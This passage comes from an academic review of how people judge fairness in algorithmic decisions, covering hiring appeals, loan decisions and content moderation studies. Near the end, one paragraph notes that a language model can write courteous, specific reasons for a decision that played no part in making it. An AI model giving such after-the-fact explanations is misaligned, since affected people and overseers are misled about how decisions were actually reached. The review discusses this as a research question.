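This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica showed that the tool's false alarm rates differed between groups, while other researchers found that its predictions were equally trustworthy across groups. The tool can't equalise both the trustworthiness of its predictions and its error rates unless every group reoffends at the same rate or it never makes a mistake. Many researchers conclude that fairness has several valid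 criteria that can't all be met.

Hinsch rejects this conclusion. The bank doesn't know which applicants are reliable, so it can't base its decisions on the risk that a reliable applicant faces. It should use all the evidence it has, including the software's prediction, and ask how likely that prediction is to be wrong. In this example, it is equally likely to be wrong for both groups. The bank refuses reliable borrowers at different rates in the two groups because more people in group A default. Hinsch still thinks this inequality may be unjust, but as a matter of distribution.

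This answers the bank's question better than the applicants'. When people decide whether to accept the bank's procedure, they don't yet know what it will predict about them, and someone in group A has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly refused, compared with 4 per cent in group B. Given Dworkin's concern with how a procedure distributes the risk of injustice, this seems to be a complaint about the procedure itself. Hinsch could reply that removing the difference would mean approving applicants in group A while refusing equally risky ones in group B. That is a strong reply, but it shows that two ideas of equal treatment conflict, not that one of them is about something else.

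Hinsch's test also allows a bank to use sex as a feature if it helps to predict default, even though sex doesn't itself make anyone less reliable. People in the surveys were least willing to accept this kind of feature. Hinsch argues that a fact used in statistical prediction needs to be predictive but doesn't need to cause the behaviour. But someone refused a loan partly because of her sex might reasonably want to be judged on what she has done.

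The test is less complete than the phrase "a single formal condition" suggests. Hinsch also requires procedures to have a legitimate purpose and reasonable accuracy, since predictions could be equally bad for everyone. By the definitions used for courts and platforms, the share of refusals that are correct is a fact about results, so two banks could have identical figures even if only one used applicants' stolen medical records.

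### What a list of inputs leaves out

Looking at inputs would distinguish those two banks, but an algorithm can also use acceptable information unfairly. In their survey of recent research, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their demographic group. The software approves both, but counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard propose that the reasons for a model's decision should not depend on group membership once the relevant facts are the same.

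That proposal also reduces accuracy if debt really predicts default better in one group than in another. It is hard to enforce, too. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a finished model from the outside can certify that the model's reasoning is fair, partly because developers can build discriminatory models that produce innocent-looking explanations.

Procedural fairness covers more than what information a decision uses. Suppose a bank considers only income and repayment history, which nearly everyone accepts, and weighs them identically for all applicants. If it records a man's salary wrongly and gives him no chance to check or correct it, he could object to the process even if he accepts that the bank should consider his salary. Leventhal's rules of correctability and representativeness concern this part of the process, as do the philosophical arguments for a hearing.

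## Do people want human decisions and appeals from automated systems only to correct errors?

Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant, and she asks for a person to review her application. She may think the software made a mistake, or she may think a person should take responsibility for rejecting her. Asking whether she wants a review won't reveal her reason, because she wants one either way. The two reasons lead to different predictions only when the software's accuracy changes. If she wants a review to correct errors, she should want it less when the software makes fewer mistakes.

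Imagine Maya cares only about mistakes, while Tom cares only about having a person answer to him. Researchers ask both to rate how much they value a right to review, from 0 to 10.

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 30% | 9 | 6 |

Maya and Tom will give the same answer in a study that fixes the error rate at 20 per cent. A study that never mentions an error rate has a worse problem, because each participant imagines a rate that the researchers don't know. Most research on automated decisions before 2026 had one of these problems, or asked people about decisions that affected somebody else.

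### What people dislike about automated decisions

People interviewed about automated decisions have objected both to possible errors and to how the decisions treat people. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which software refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, took passengers off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account. One participant thought that asking people more questions would show that some of them were fine, which is a complaint about mistakes, but also complained that nobody could negotiate with the software. The remark quoted in the title seems to express a concern about dignity, but the same speaker also said that the software ignored the man's actual ability.

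Binns and colleagues followed the interviews with two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, on how software should explain its decisions. Every case ended badly for the person concerned, nobody learned how often the software was wrong, and nobody could appeal. The researchers had dropped a standard question about whether people could express their views, partly because it made little sense to participants when the decision-maker was a computer. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether people wanted a hearing or why.

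The study of how people judge the fairness of algorithmic decisions was a young field with little agreement about what to measure. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found 39 empirical studies, 23 of them from the United States. Some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of facts that an algorithm uses, while social scientists usually used it more broadly, to include whether anyone could reverse a decision.

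A person's own result can also affect how fair she thinks a process is more than the features of the process do. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment in which 579 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk were told that an algorithm had decided whether they earned a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. In fact, they passed or failed at random. Failing lowered their ratings of fairness by about 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Being told that the algorithm made more mistakes about some groups, such as women, lowered the ratings by only 0.40. Having staff consider each case before the final decision made no significant difference.

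That last result doesn't show that people are indifferent to human review, because the fairness score also measured expected accuracy. Wang, Harper and Zhu averaged six questions, including whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. Someone who wanted a human to decide because it seemed more respectful, but didn't expect better decisions, would hardly have raised the score.

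Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate procedures for ordering police searches, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees. Participants did not learn how any case turned out, so the results could not affect their ratings. Each participant read about one of four arrangements in all three settings.

| Who decides | Fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
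|---|---|---|
| Officials, who use software but always analyse the case themselves | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Officials alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Officials, who usually rely on the software alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone, which officials can't override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The combination of software and careful officials ranked first, and accuracy seems to explain much of its appeal. Its lead over officials alone shrank from 0.25 points to 0.11 once Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for how accurate people expected each arrangement to be. The same adjustment only reduced the gap between software alone and officials alone from 0.25 to 0.21, so people seem to dislike full automation for some reason other than the mistakes they expect it to make.

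The evidence for this is indirect, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach measured beliefs about accuracy but did not vary accuracy itself. People who already think a procedure is fair may call it accurate for that reason. They may also think that software is accurate overall but discriminates against minorities, which is still a worry about results. The preference for humans also did not hold for police searches, where participants rated an officer's decision and the software's about equally fair (4.51 and 4.50).

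### Oversight, a right to contest, and reasons

An employee might check the cases that an automated system is unsure about, or step in only when the person affected objects. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared these two roles in an experiment with 267 people. Participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank's system had rejected. The descriptions varied in whether an employee checked uncertain cases, whether the bank explained its decision, and whether Kim could contest it.

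Giving Kim the right to contest the decision clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness. Ratings differed little between letting Kim send new information for the same system to reconsider and letting Kim ask a different person to decide afresh. Having an employee check uncertain cases had no detectable effect, and a further analysis provided some support for there being no effect. Even so, 75 participants wrote that they wanted more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee was checking uncertain cases.

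The effect of the right to contest is partly due to the questionnaire, because one of its seven questions about procedural fairness was about whether the decision could be corrected. The right had by far its clearest effect on answers to that question. It also improved ratings of whether Kim had a voice, from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65 on a scale from −3 to 3, but participants on average still disagreed that Kim had much of a say. Yurrita and colleagues did not say how often the system was wrong. If participants assumed that it often was, they had reason to value the right solely as a way to correct errors.

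In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on refugee accommodation, daycare places and university admission. Overall, participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones, but giving reasons that addressed the individual case narrowed this gap and in some cases effectively closed it. People might value an explanation as a form of recognition, since it doesn't reverse a mistake. But an explanation also helps them spot mistakes, and specific reasons may make a decision look more likely to be right.

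### Choosing between a human and an algorithm with the same record

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans. Participants saw varying figures for how often each decision-maker wrongly jailed people or refused them loans, and for how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted. When a human was paired with an algorithm, the figures for both came from the same range. Participants still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 for loans.

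A worse record hurt humans and algorithms by almost the same amount in these contests, so the average preference for a human was about as large when both made many mistakes as when both made few, contrary to what Maya's reasoning would predict.

But participants may not have believed the figures. In the pretrial scenario, about a third thought that real-world algorithms are fairer than humans and better at keeping crime down, and these people chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent who believed the opposite chose the human 63 per cent of the time. Some participants may therefore have preferred the human because they expected a human to do better, despite the figures they were shown. Bansak and Paulson also asked people to judge decisions about others, and none of the decision-makers offered an appeal.

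### Eight choices between hiring systems

In September 2026, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt reported an experiment with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, three-quarters of whom reported that AI had evaluated them before. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems, which varied in their error rate and in whether they gave a right to appeal. From each pair, participants chose the system they would prefer to be evaluated by.

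The systems varied in six features. The AI decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed. It wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The other four features were each present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an opt-out that let applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

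This method is called a conjoint experiment. A computer sets each feature at random, so systems with an appeal are on average the same in every other respect as those without one. Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9 per cent of the time and systems without one 42.3 per cent of the time. Adding an appeal therefore raised the chance that a system was chosen by 15.6 percentage points on average.

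| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of the AI alone | +0.287 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of the AI alone | +0.257 |
| Adding an appeal | +0.156 |
| Adding an opt-out | +0.129 |
| Adding an explanation | +0.128 |
| Adding a bias audit | +0.068 |
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |

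Taken together, the two arrangements with a human raised the probability by 0.272, so having a human decide influenced choices about as much as wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. These effects are averages over both people and systems, so they don't show how many people want each feature. A few participants who care intensely about appeals can affect the average as much as many who care slightly.

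### Does an appeal matter more when mistakes are common?

At a single error rate, these effects would be consistent with both Maya's view and Tom's, so the test is whether they grow as errors become more common. The effect of an appeal was 0.150 at an error rate of 10 per cent, and the estimated change between 10 and 30 per cent was 0.001. For comparison, if the value of an appeal were strictly proportional to the error rate, its average effect of 0.156, which corresponds to the middle rate of 20 per cent, would imply an effect of about 0.08 at 10 per cent and about 0.23 at 30 per cent, a rise of 0.156.

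A small or noisy experiment can miss a real change, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they announced they would treat a change of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, lay between −0.05 and 0.05.

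| Feature | Rise from 10% to 30% errors if its value were proportional | Observed change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.156 | 0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |
| Human decision | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |

The appeal, opt-out, explanation and audit all passed. The appeal is the most informative case because it most directly reverses a wrongful rejection. An opt-out leads to a decision by a human whose accuracy the researchers never stated, and an audit checks how mistakes are distributed across groups, not how many there are.

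The choice of 0.05 is a matter of judgement, and it is fairly generous. If an appeal has a fixed value plus a value proportional to the error rate, a change of 0.05 would mean that correcting errors accounts for about a third of the appeal's average value, which is not negligible. The upper end of the appeal's confidence interval is only 0.022, so correction could account for up to about a seventh. The audit's upper end is 0.032, nearly half its average effect, so the experiment provides much weaker evidence about why people value audits.

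### Why human decisions did not fit the pattern

The human decision failed the equivalence test, but its advantage over the AI alone did not grow with the error rate, as it should have if people wanted a human only to catch mistakes. The advantage was 0.285 when 10 per cent of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent.

The effect of having a human involved may look smaller when errors are common only because it is measured in percentage points. The published averages imply that a human raised a system's chance of being chosen from about 45 to 74 per cent when errors were rare, and from about 20 to 44 per cent when they were common. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the odds of being chosen rose a little more than threefold in both cases. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found no significant change in the effect when they used a statistical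 model based on odds, so they don't conclude that a human matters less when errors are common.

If the fall is real, it may be because participants took the error rate to describe the whole system, including the human's corrections. If the system still wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants, the human is evidently not catching many mistakes. On this reading, someone like Maya should be indifferent between a human and an AI with the same error rate. The large effect of a human decision would then count against the error-correction account on its own, unless participants distrusted the figures.

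When the AI screens applicants first, no human sees the people it rejects. Someone who wants a human to catch wrongful rejections should therefore strongly prefer the system in which the AI only makes suggestions, especially if the AI makes many mistakes. Participants did prefer that system, but only by 0.030, and the margin barely changed with the error rate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt hadn't planned this comparison, and the short labels that participants read may not have made the difference between the systems obvious.

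### Other explanations for the steady value of appeals

Someone who cares only about correcting mistakes could still value appeals equally at every error rate if she trusted them less at companies that made more mistakes. If she expected appeals to correct 60 per cent of wrongful rejections at an error rate of 10 per cent, 30 per cent at 20, and 20 per cent at 30, she would expect them to rescue 6 in every 100 qualified applicants in each case. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt can't rule this out, because participants knew only that an appeal was available, not how often it worked. But it seems unlikely that, across participants as a whole, trust in appeals would fall at almost exactly the rate needed to offset the greater need for them.

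They also suggest that applicants may read the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than its stated error rate implies, since an employer who invites challenges presumably expects its decisions to be upheld. Such an applicant would care about good decisions and not about being heard, but she would value the appeal as evidence of the system's accuracy rather than as a way to correct errors.

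Applicants may also want an appeal simply because they want the job. An appeal gives a rejected applicant another chance whether or not the first decision was mistaken, and an applicant who doubts her own qualifications may value that chance most. This motive has little to do with how often the software wrongly rejects qualified people, but it is entirely about the result. Thibaut and Walker's critics described this same wish to win, and the experiment can't rule it out.

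The format of the experiment may also have hidden a connection between appeals and errors. Participants compared systems using a table of six features, and they might have scored each feature separately and chosen the system with the higher total. They would then have valued an appeal equally at every error rate, whatever their reason for liking appeals. One result suggests that some participants did this. An opt-out gives access to a human from the start, so it should be worth much less when a human is already deciding, but its effect was the same either way. Most participants noticed the error rates, since 92 per cent correctly answered afterwards that these had varied, but they may not have worked out what the rates implied for the value of an appeal.

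The experiment also didn't include an error-free system. Wrongly rejecting one qualified applicant in ten is a serious failure, and people may value an appeal about equally whenever there is a real risk of error, whatever the size of the risk, just as many people want a smoke alarm without knowing how common fires are where they live. If this is why appeals kept their value, that value would drop sharply as the error rate approached zero. A better test would include software that is never wrong and tell participants how often appeals succeed.

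The systems were also imaginary, so participants did not have to spend the time and effort that a real appeal takes. They could not turn down both systems, as real applicants might by looking for another job. They also chose before anyone had rejected them, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that procedures usually matter most to people whose outcome is bad.

Even with these doubts, the results count against the simple claim that people value an appeal in proportion to the mistakes it might correct. The predicted rise was far larger than any change consistent with the data, and participants clearly cared about mistakes in general. The best-supported conclusion is that something besides the stated error rate accounts for most of an appeal's value to job seekers. Respect is a plausible explanation, since people in earlier experiments valued having a say even after the decision. But Wang, Sturgis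 and de Kadt didn't measure whether participants wanted respect, distrusted unaccountable systems or hoped for a second chance. They also didn't ask whether employers owe applicants an appeal, so their results can't show that participants had non-consequentialist reasons for wanting one.

### Rights that people can use and duties to supervise

Laws on automated decisions differ in whether they give anything to people the software rejects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt compare three of these laws.

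| Law | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016), Article 22 | A qualified right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, with rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), Articles 14 and 26 | A duty to ensure human oversight of high-risk systems, including specified recruitment systems |
| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | A bias audit, and a notice that explains how to ask for an alternative process |

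Article 22 comes closest to the appeal and opt-out in the experiment because a rejected applicant can invoke it herself, though it applies only to some decisions and has exceptions. The notice under the New York law mentions an alternative, but the implementing rules don't require employers to provide it, so applicants have no guaranteed opt-out. The law does guarantee an audit, which had the smallest effect on job seekers' choices.

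The experiment is harder to apply to the oversight duty in the Artificial Intelligence Act, because job seekers strongly preferred systems in which a human decided, and a supervisor need not decide anything. Yurrita and colleagues found no effect when an employee only checked the cases that a bank's software was unsure about. Although one experiment had people choose between systems and the other had them rate a single system, the contrast suggests that a duty to supervise may not give applicants what they valued in a human decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt add that human reviewers sometimes defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check.

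Henning and Langenbach point out that, besides its provisions on oversight, the Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An explanation mattered to job seekers about as much as an opt-out did. It can help a rejected applicant argue her case, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to reconsider.

If appeals served only to correct mistakes, a legislature could reasonably let employers drop them once their software became accurate enough. The job seekers' choices suggest that applicants would still mind losing the right to appeal, at least while the software wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants. That is a reason to expect complaints, but it doesn't prove that the law should forbid the change.

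Employers may miss those complaints if they look only at how many people apply. On average, participants rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but rated an employer's right to decide this way at 2.85. Someone who needs a job may apply even if she thinks the employer has no right to use AI to decide.

A right to contest a decision may also be of little use to someone who has to exercise it alone. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it, and a clear account of who was responsible. In the job seekers' experiment, the word "Available" could mean either a prompt review by someone who could change the decision or a form that nobody reads.

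## How much do process and result each count when people judge content moderation?

The job seekers who valued a right to appeal were choosing between hiring systems before anyone had judged them. On social media, people usually form an opinion of the moderators after seeing a decision, such as when a post has disappeared or one they find vile is still up. Their opinion may depend on how the platform reached the decision or only on whether they like the result.

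### Four processes and nine disputed posts

Pan and colleagues compared the influence of process and result in a single experiment. They collected 58 real Facebook posts that might count as hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation, and asked 56 people which ones Facebook should remove. They then selected nine posts, eight of them because they divided opinion sharply and evenly.

In the main survey, 93 US Facebook users each saw four of these posts. They first said, on a five-point scale, whether the post should come down. They then learned whether it had come down and who had decided. In fact, Pan and colleagues had chosen both at random, which they revealed only at the end. Every participant saw one decision from each of four sources:

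- a contractor whom Facebook employed and trained in a workshop
- an algorithm that Facebook's engineers built and trained on examples
- a jury of six randomly selected Facebook users, who received training, discussed the post by video and reached a unanimous decision
- a panel of six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights, who also discussed the post by video and agreed unanimously

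Participants rated each source from 1 to 5 on five statements, for example that it can be trusted. The ratings add up to a perceived legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

Each step towards the result a participant wanted raised the score by 1.87 points. Getting the opposite of what one strongly wanted is four steps from getting exactly that, so outcome alignment could change the score by about 7.5 points. The largest gap between processes was 1.81 points, with expert panels scoring above algorithms. Expert panels also scored 1.68 points above user juries, which Pan and colleagues had expected to come first because juries are more democratic. Contractors came second, but their scores didn't differ significantly from any of the others. Pan and colleagues conclude that the influence of outcome alignment "far outstrips" that of the processes they compared.

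### Is 7.4 against 1.81 a fair comparison?

The 7.4 figure is the difference between people at opposite ends of an opinion scale, while 1.81 is the difference between two descriptions of a couple of sentences each. One step of alignment, such as from having no preference to mildly getting one's way, is worth 1.87 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with a panel of experts.

The four processes were also all fairly respectable. None had moderators who took bribes, removed posts by people they disliked or threw complaints away. Including a process like that would probably have made the gap between the best and the worst much wider. Even among respectable processes, the details matter. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate imaginary juries that decide whether content is harmfully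 misleading. People preferred experts to ordinary users, but juries of users gained legitimacy when they were larger, had to show relevant knowledge and discussed the content. People rated the best of these juries about as legitimate as experts.

Outcome alignment, by contrast, could vary as much as an experiment allows, because the decisions were random and the posts divisive. Pan and colleagues report that alignment alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in legitimacy scores. That share would shrink on a platform whose decisions most people accept. Suppose everyone either mildly agrees or mildly disagrees with a decision, a difference of two steps or about 3.7 points. If 95 per cent agree, alignment adds only about a fifth as much variance to the scores as it would if people were evenly split, although it matters just as much to each person.

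The score is also weighted towards outcomes, because one of its five statements is about satisfaction with how the source handled "this moderation decision". Pan and colleagues estimated the effects on each statement separately, so this one can be set aside. The first column of figures below is four times their estimate for one step of alignment.

| Statement (rated 1–5) | From the least to the most wanted result | From algorithm to expert panel |
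|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with how it handled this decision | 2.64 | 0.08 |
| It can be fair and impartial | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| It can be trusted | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Facebook should keep using it | 1.36 | 0.39 |
| It should be the authority that decides | 1.32 | 0.47 |

On the statement about fairness, the full range of alignment had about three times the effect of changing from algorithm to experts, compared with four times in the total score. So people called a source less fair when it reached a decision they disliked, but the total score overstates how much.

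Participants never experienced any of the processes, and their judgments of the labels depended on how the survey asked for them. When they rated the four sources one at a time, algorithms got the lowest marks for fairness and impartiality. When they compared all four at the end, 51 per cent named the algorithm as the most impartial, mostly because they thought it had no beliefs or agenda. Since the effect of a label can change direction with the way the question is asked, it is a poor measure of how much people care about process.

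Judging a process by its results can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks a post is dangerous has reason to doubt the judgement of an expert panel that left it up. Many participants reasoned this way, citing the survey's examples to explain why they did or didn't trust a source. The examples were worthless as evidence because the decisions were random, but participants didn't know that. Part of the effect of alignment may therefore come from people who want a reliable process and have only one decision to judge it by.

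Finally, these participants were bystanders, with no post to lose and no use for an appeal. They were also judging posts about subjects such as racism and vaccination, on which many people hold the kind of moral conviction that made Skitka and Houston's students care so much about the verdict. The experiment shows that agreement with a decision matters more to bystanders judging divisive posts than which of four plausible bodies made it, but not that results outweigh process in general.

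### People whose own posts came down

In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who did have something at stake. Working with Twitter, they invited users in English-speaking countries who had recently broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Twitter had made these users acknowledge the violation and delete the post before they could use their accounts again. Of the 186,405 people who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it.

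In the survey, users said whether the process had been fair overall and whether they agreed with the decision. They also responded to seven statements about the procedure, such as that Twitter had explained its decision, let them give their point of view and treated them with respect. Katsaros and colleagues estimated that a user's rating of overall fairness was 0.52 standard deviations higher when their rating of the procedure was one standard deviation higher, and 0.35 standard deviations higher when their agreement with the decision was one standard deviation higher.

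Much of the apparent reversal of Pan's result comes from how the two studies were designed. Everyone in the Twitter survey had lost their post, so although users could agree or disagree with the decision, results had less room to vary than in Pan's experiment. The overall fairness question also referred to "the process", which directs attention to procedure. An average of seven answers contains less random noise than a single answer, which by itself tends to produce a stronger association.

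Twitter put everyone through much the same steps, so the procedure barely varied either. When one user felt respected and another didn't, they were mostly interpreting the same treatment differently. A user who accepted that her post was abusive may have found the message polite, while one who thought her post was harmless may have found the same message insulting. The survey can't show whether respectful treatment led users to think the process was fair, or whether accepting the result led them to call the process respectful.

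Among the seven statements, being treated with respect correlated most strongly with overall fairness (0.64), followed by understanding why the post had to be removed (0.61). Having a chance to give one's point of view correlated least (0.42). The strong correlation for respect surprised Katsaros and colleagues, since no employee of the company had spoken to these users. They suggest that the silence may have felt disrespectful. An explanation can also tell users about the rules, as a quarter of those surveyed didn't know, or weren't sure, whether Twitter had any rules about behaviour.

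YouTube moderation can cut a creator's income by limiting the advertisements on a video. Ma and Kou (2022), in *I'm not sure what difference is between their content and mine*, interviewed 21 YouTubers who made money from their videos and had experienced moderation. The interviewees judged the fairness of moderation mainly by whether YouTube treated them as it treated other creators, whether its decisions were consistent with each other and with its policies, and whether they had any voice in how its algorithms decide who sees a video.

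The first two complaints are about results as well as process, since inconsistent decisions cost some creators income that others keep. The interviews therefore show that creators care about more than whether they won, but not that they care about procedure apart from its results. They also can't show how much each concern matters. Ma and Kou found some interviewees by searching Twitter for posts about lost advertising income, so people with a grievance were probably overrepresented.

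A better comparison would include people who wanted opposite things from the same moderators. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler made this comparison on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor in *Different Sides of Fairness* (2025). According to the lecture slides *Psychology of Content Moderation*, they surveyed 2,536 users who had recently reported something and 1,004 whose content Nextdoor had removed. They measured the fairness of the procedure with ten questions and the fairness of the result with two separate questions. They also tracked both groups' activity on the site for the next three months.

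### Rating a process before there is a result

Another way to isolate process is to ask people about it before they know the result. Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 Americans to choose one of seven rule-breaking posts and report it, and never told them what happened to the post. Each participant used one of 54 versions of a reporting form, which varied in how finely they classified violations, how much of the rules they showed, whether they included a text box for comments, and whether they said a human or an automated moderator would review the report.

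The text box had the clearest effect. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the form let people fully express their objections rose from 4.94 without a box to 5.67 with one. Showing the rules raised transparency ratings from 5.15 to 5.33, or to 5.44 when the form also gave examples. Saying who would review the report did not significantly change any rating. No feature of the form clearly convinced people that the platform would treat all reports alike, whoever sent them.

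So the design of a process can change how people rate it when there is no result to react to. But the finding about the text box shows little more than that people noticed it, since a box for writing objections obviously makes it easier to express them. Shim and Jhaver didn't ask participants whether the process was fair overall. The box also made reporting slightly more demanding, which a platform would have to weigh against the benefit.

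Shim and Jhaver call their approach non-consequentialist because they asked about the procedure regardless of the final decision. That describes what participants judged but leaves open why they judged it that way. A participant may like the text box because it helps moderators reach the right decision, which is an instrumental reason and may well be a consequentialist one. The wording of the form suggested this reason, since it said that comments would "help us review this post". As with the job seekers, researchers would have to vary something else to separate the reasons, such as how often moderators get reports wrong or whether anyone reads the comments.

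### An appeal that didn't make moderation seem fairer

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested whether letting people appeal makes moderation seem fairer, as it should if people value a say even after a decision. In a large online experiment, they compared several ways of contesting a moderation algorithm's unfavourable decisions with having no appeal. None of the forms of appeal improved people's views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or made them feel more in control.

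Two later papers misreport what Vaccaro and colleagues found. Ma and Kou write that perceived fairness increased after users received explanations. Shim and Jhaver cite the experiment for the claim that people who see a procedure as fair are more satisfied with an unfavourable outcome. A reader who relied on these accounts would think the evidence for appeals was stronger than it is.

The written appeals suggest one reason for the result. People contested the decision, but also the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole. An appeal that can only reverse one decision doesn't answer those broader objections, and it may even remind people of them.

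The result seems to conflict with the experiment in which a right to contest a refused loan raised fairness ratings. But that rise was partly due to the questionnaire, and participants were reading about somebody else's right to contest, not writing an appeal themselves. The job seekers also chose among systems in advance. Someone can reasonably prefer a platform that offers appeals and still feel no better about it while writing one.

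The experiment also does not show that appeals are useless. An appeal that restores wrongly removed posts does good even if the people who use it remain angry. Someone applying Posner's formula would count the corrected mistakes, and someone judging the process by respect would ask whether anybody considered what the user wrote. Neither would need fairness ratings to rise.

### Human moderators and machines

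In *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues asked 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal about the deletion of other people's posts. They varied whether the post contained hate speech or only profanity, whether a human or an algorithm had deleted it, and whether the deletion came with no explanation, a link to the platform's general guidelines, or a specific reason.

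People found algorithms more transparent than human moderators, especially when nobody gave a reason for the deletion. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people assume that an algorithm follows a rule, whereas a human who gives no reason could be acting on a whim. If so, they are rating how they imagine the moderator works, and an algorithm they rate as transparent could still be impossible for an outsider to inspect.

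Sending people to the general guidelines lowered their trust and made the outcome seem less fair, whereas displaying the rules in Shim and Jhaver's form made the process seem more transparent. The rules help someone decide whether to report a post, but after a deletion, a link to the whole rulebook leaves the reader to work out which rule the post broke.

Across these studies, whether a human or a machine decides makes a small or inconsistent difference. Pan found no significant difference in legitimacy between contractors and algorithms, and Shim and Jhaver found none in consistency, transparency or voice. Yet having a human decide was among the features that mattered most to job seekers. Less is usually at stake when a platform deletes a stranger's post than when an employer rejects an application. Users may also doubt that they would get a better hearing from a contractor with a queue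 of posts to clear than from software. In Pan's survey, the most common reasons for distrusting contractors were that a single person is biased and that contractors carry out the platform's agenda.

These experiments described older kinds of software. A quarter of Pan's participants complained that algorithms can't follow the nuance and context of human language. A language model can take into account the conversation around a post, identify which words broke which rule, and respond to an appeal. That weakens the objection about nuance, and people can no longer learn much about what they are judging from a one-line label such as "automated moderator".

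Language models would also make it easier to mistake a good explanation for a fair process. A model can write a courteous, specific reason for any decision, even a wrong one, and that reason may have played no part in the decision. Researchers could test whether users mind this by asking them to choose between two systems with the same error rate, one with clumsy but true explanations and one with polished explanations written after the decision.

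### Why compliance doesn't measure fairness

Users' obedience does not necessarily show that moderation is fair, but platforms can observe what users do more easily than what they think. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Volunteers and automated accounts moderate Reddit's thousands of communities and often leave a public message explaining why they removed a post. Zhou and colleagues sorted these messages by whether they came from a bot, a shared moderator-team account or an individual's account, and tracked what each user did next.

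They estimated two probabilities for every user. The first was that the user had started to self-censor, meaning that their posting fell unusually sharply. The second was that the user was resisting, meaning that moderators kept having to act against them. Compliance was the probability of doing neither:

compliance = (1 − probability of self-censorship) × (1 − probability of resistance)

A user with a 10 per cent probability of self-censorship and a 5 per cent probability of resistance scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

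Compliance was highest after messages from bots. It was 0.078 lower after messages from team accounts and 0.045 lower after messages from individuals. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally because the bot seems to apply a rule without judging them. This is plausible, but they measured only behaviour, not what users thought of the bots.

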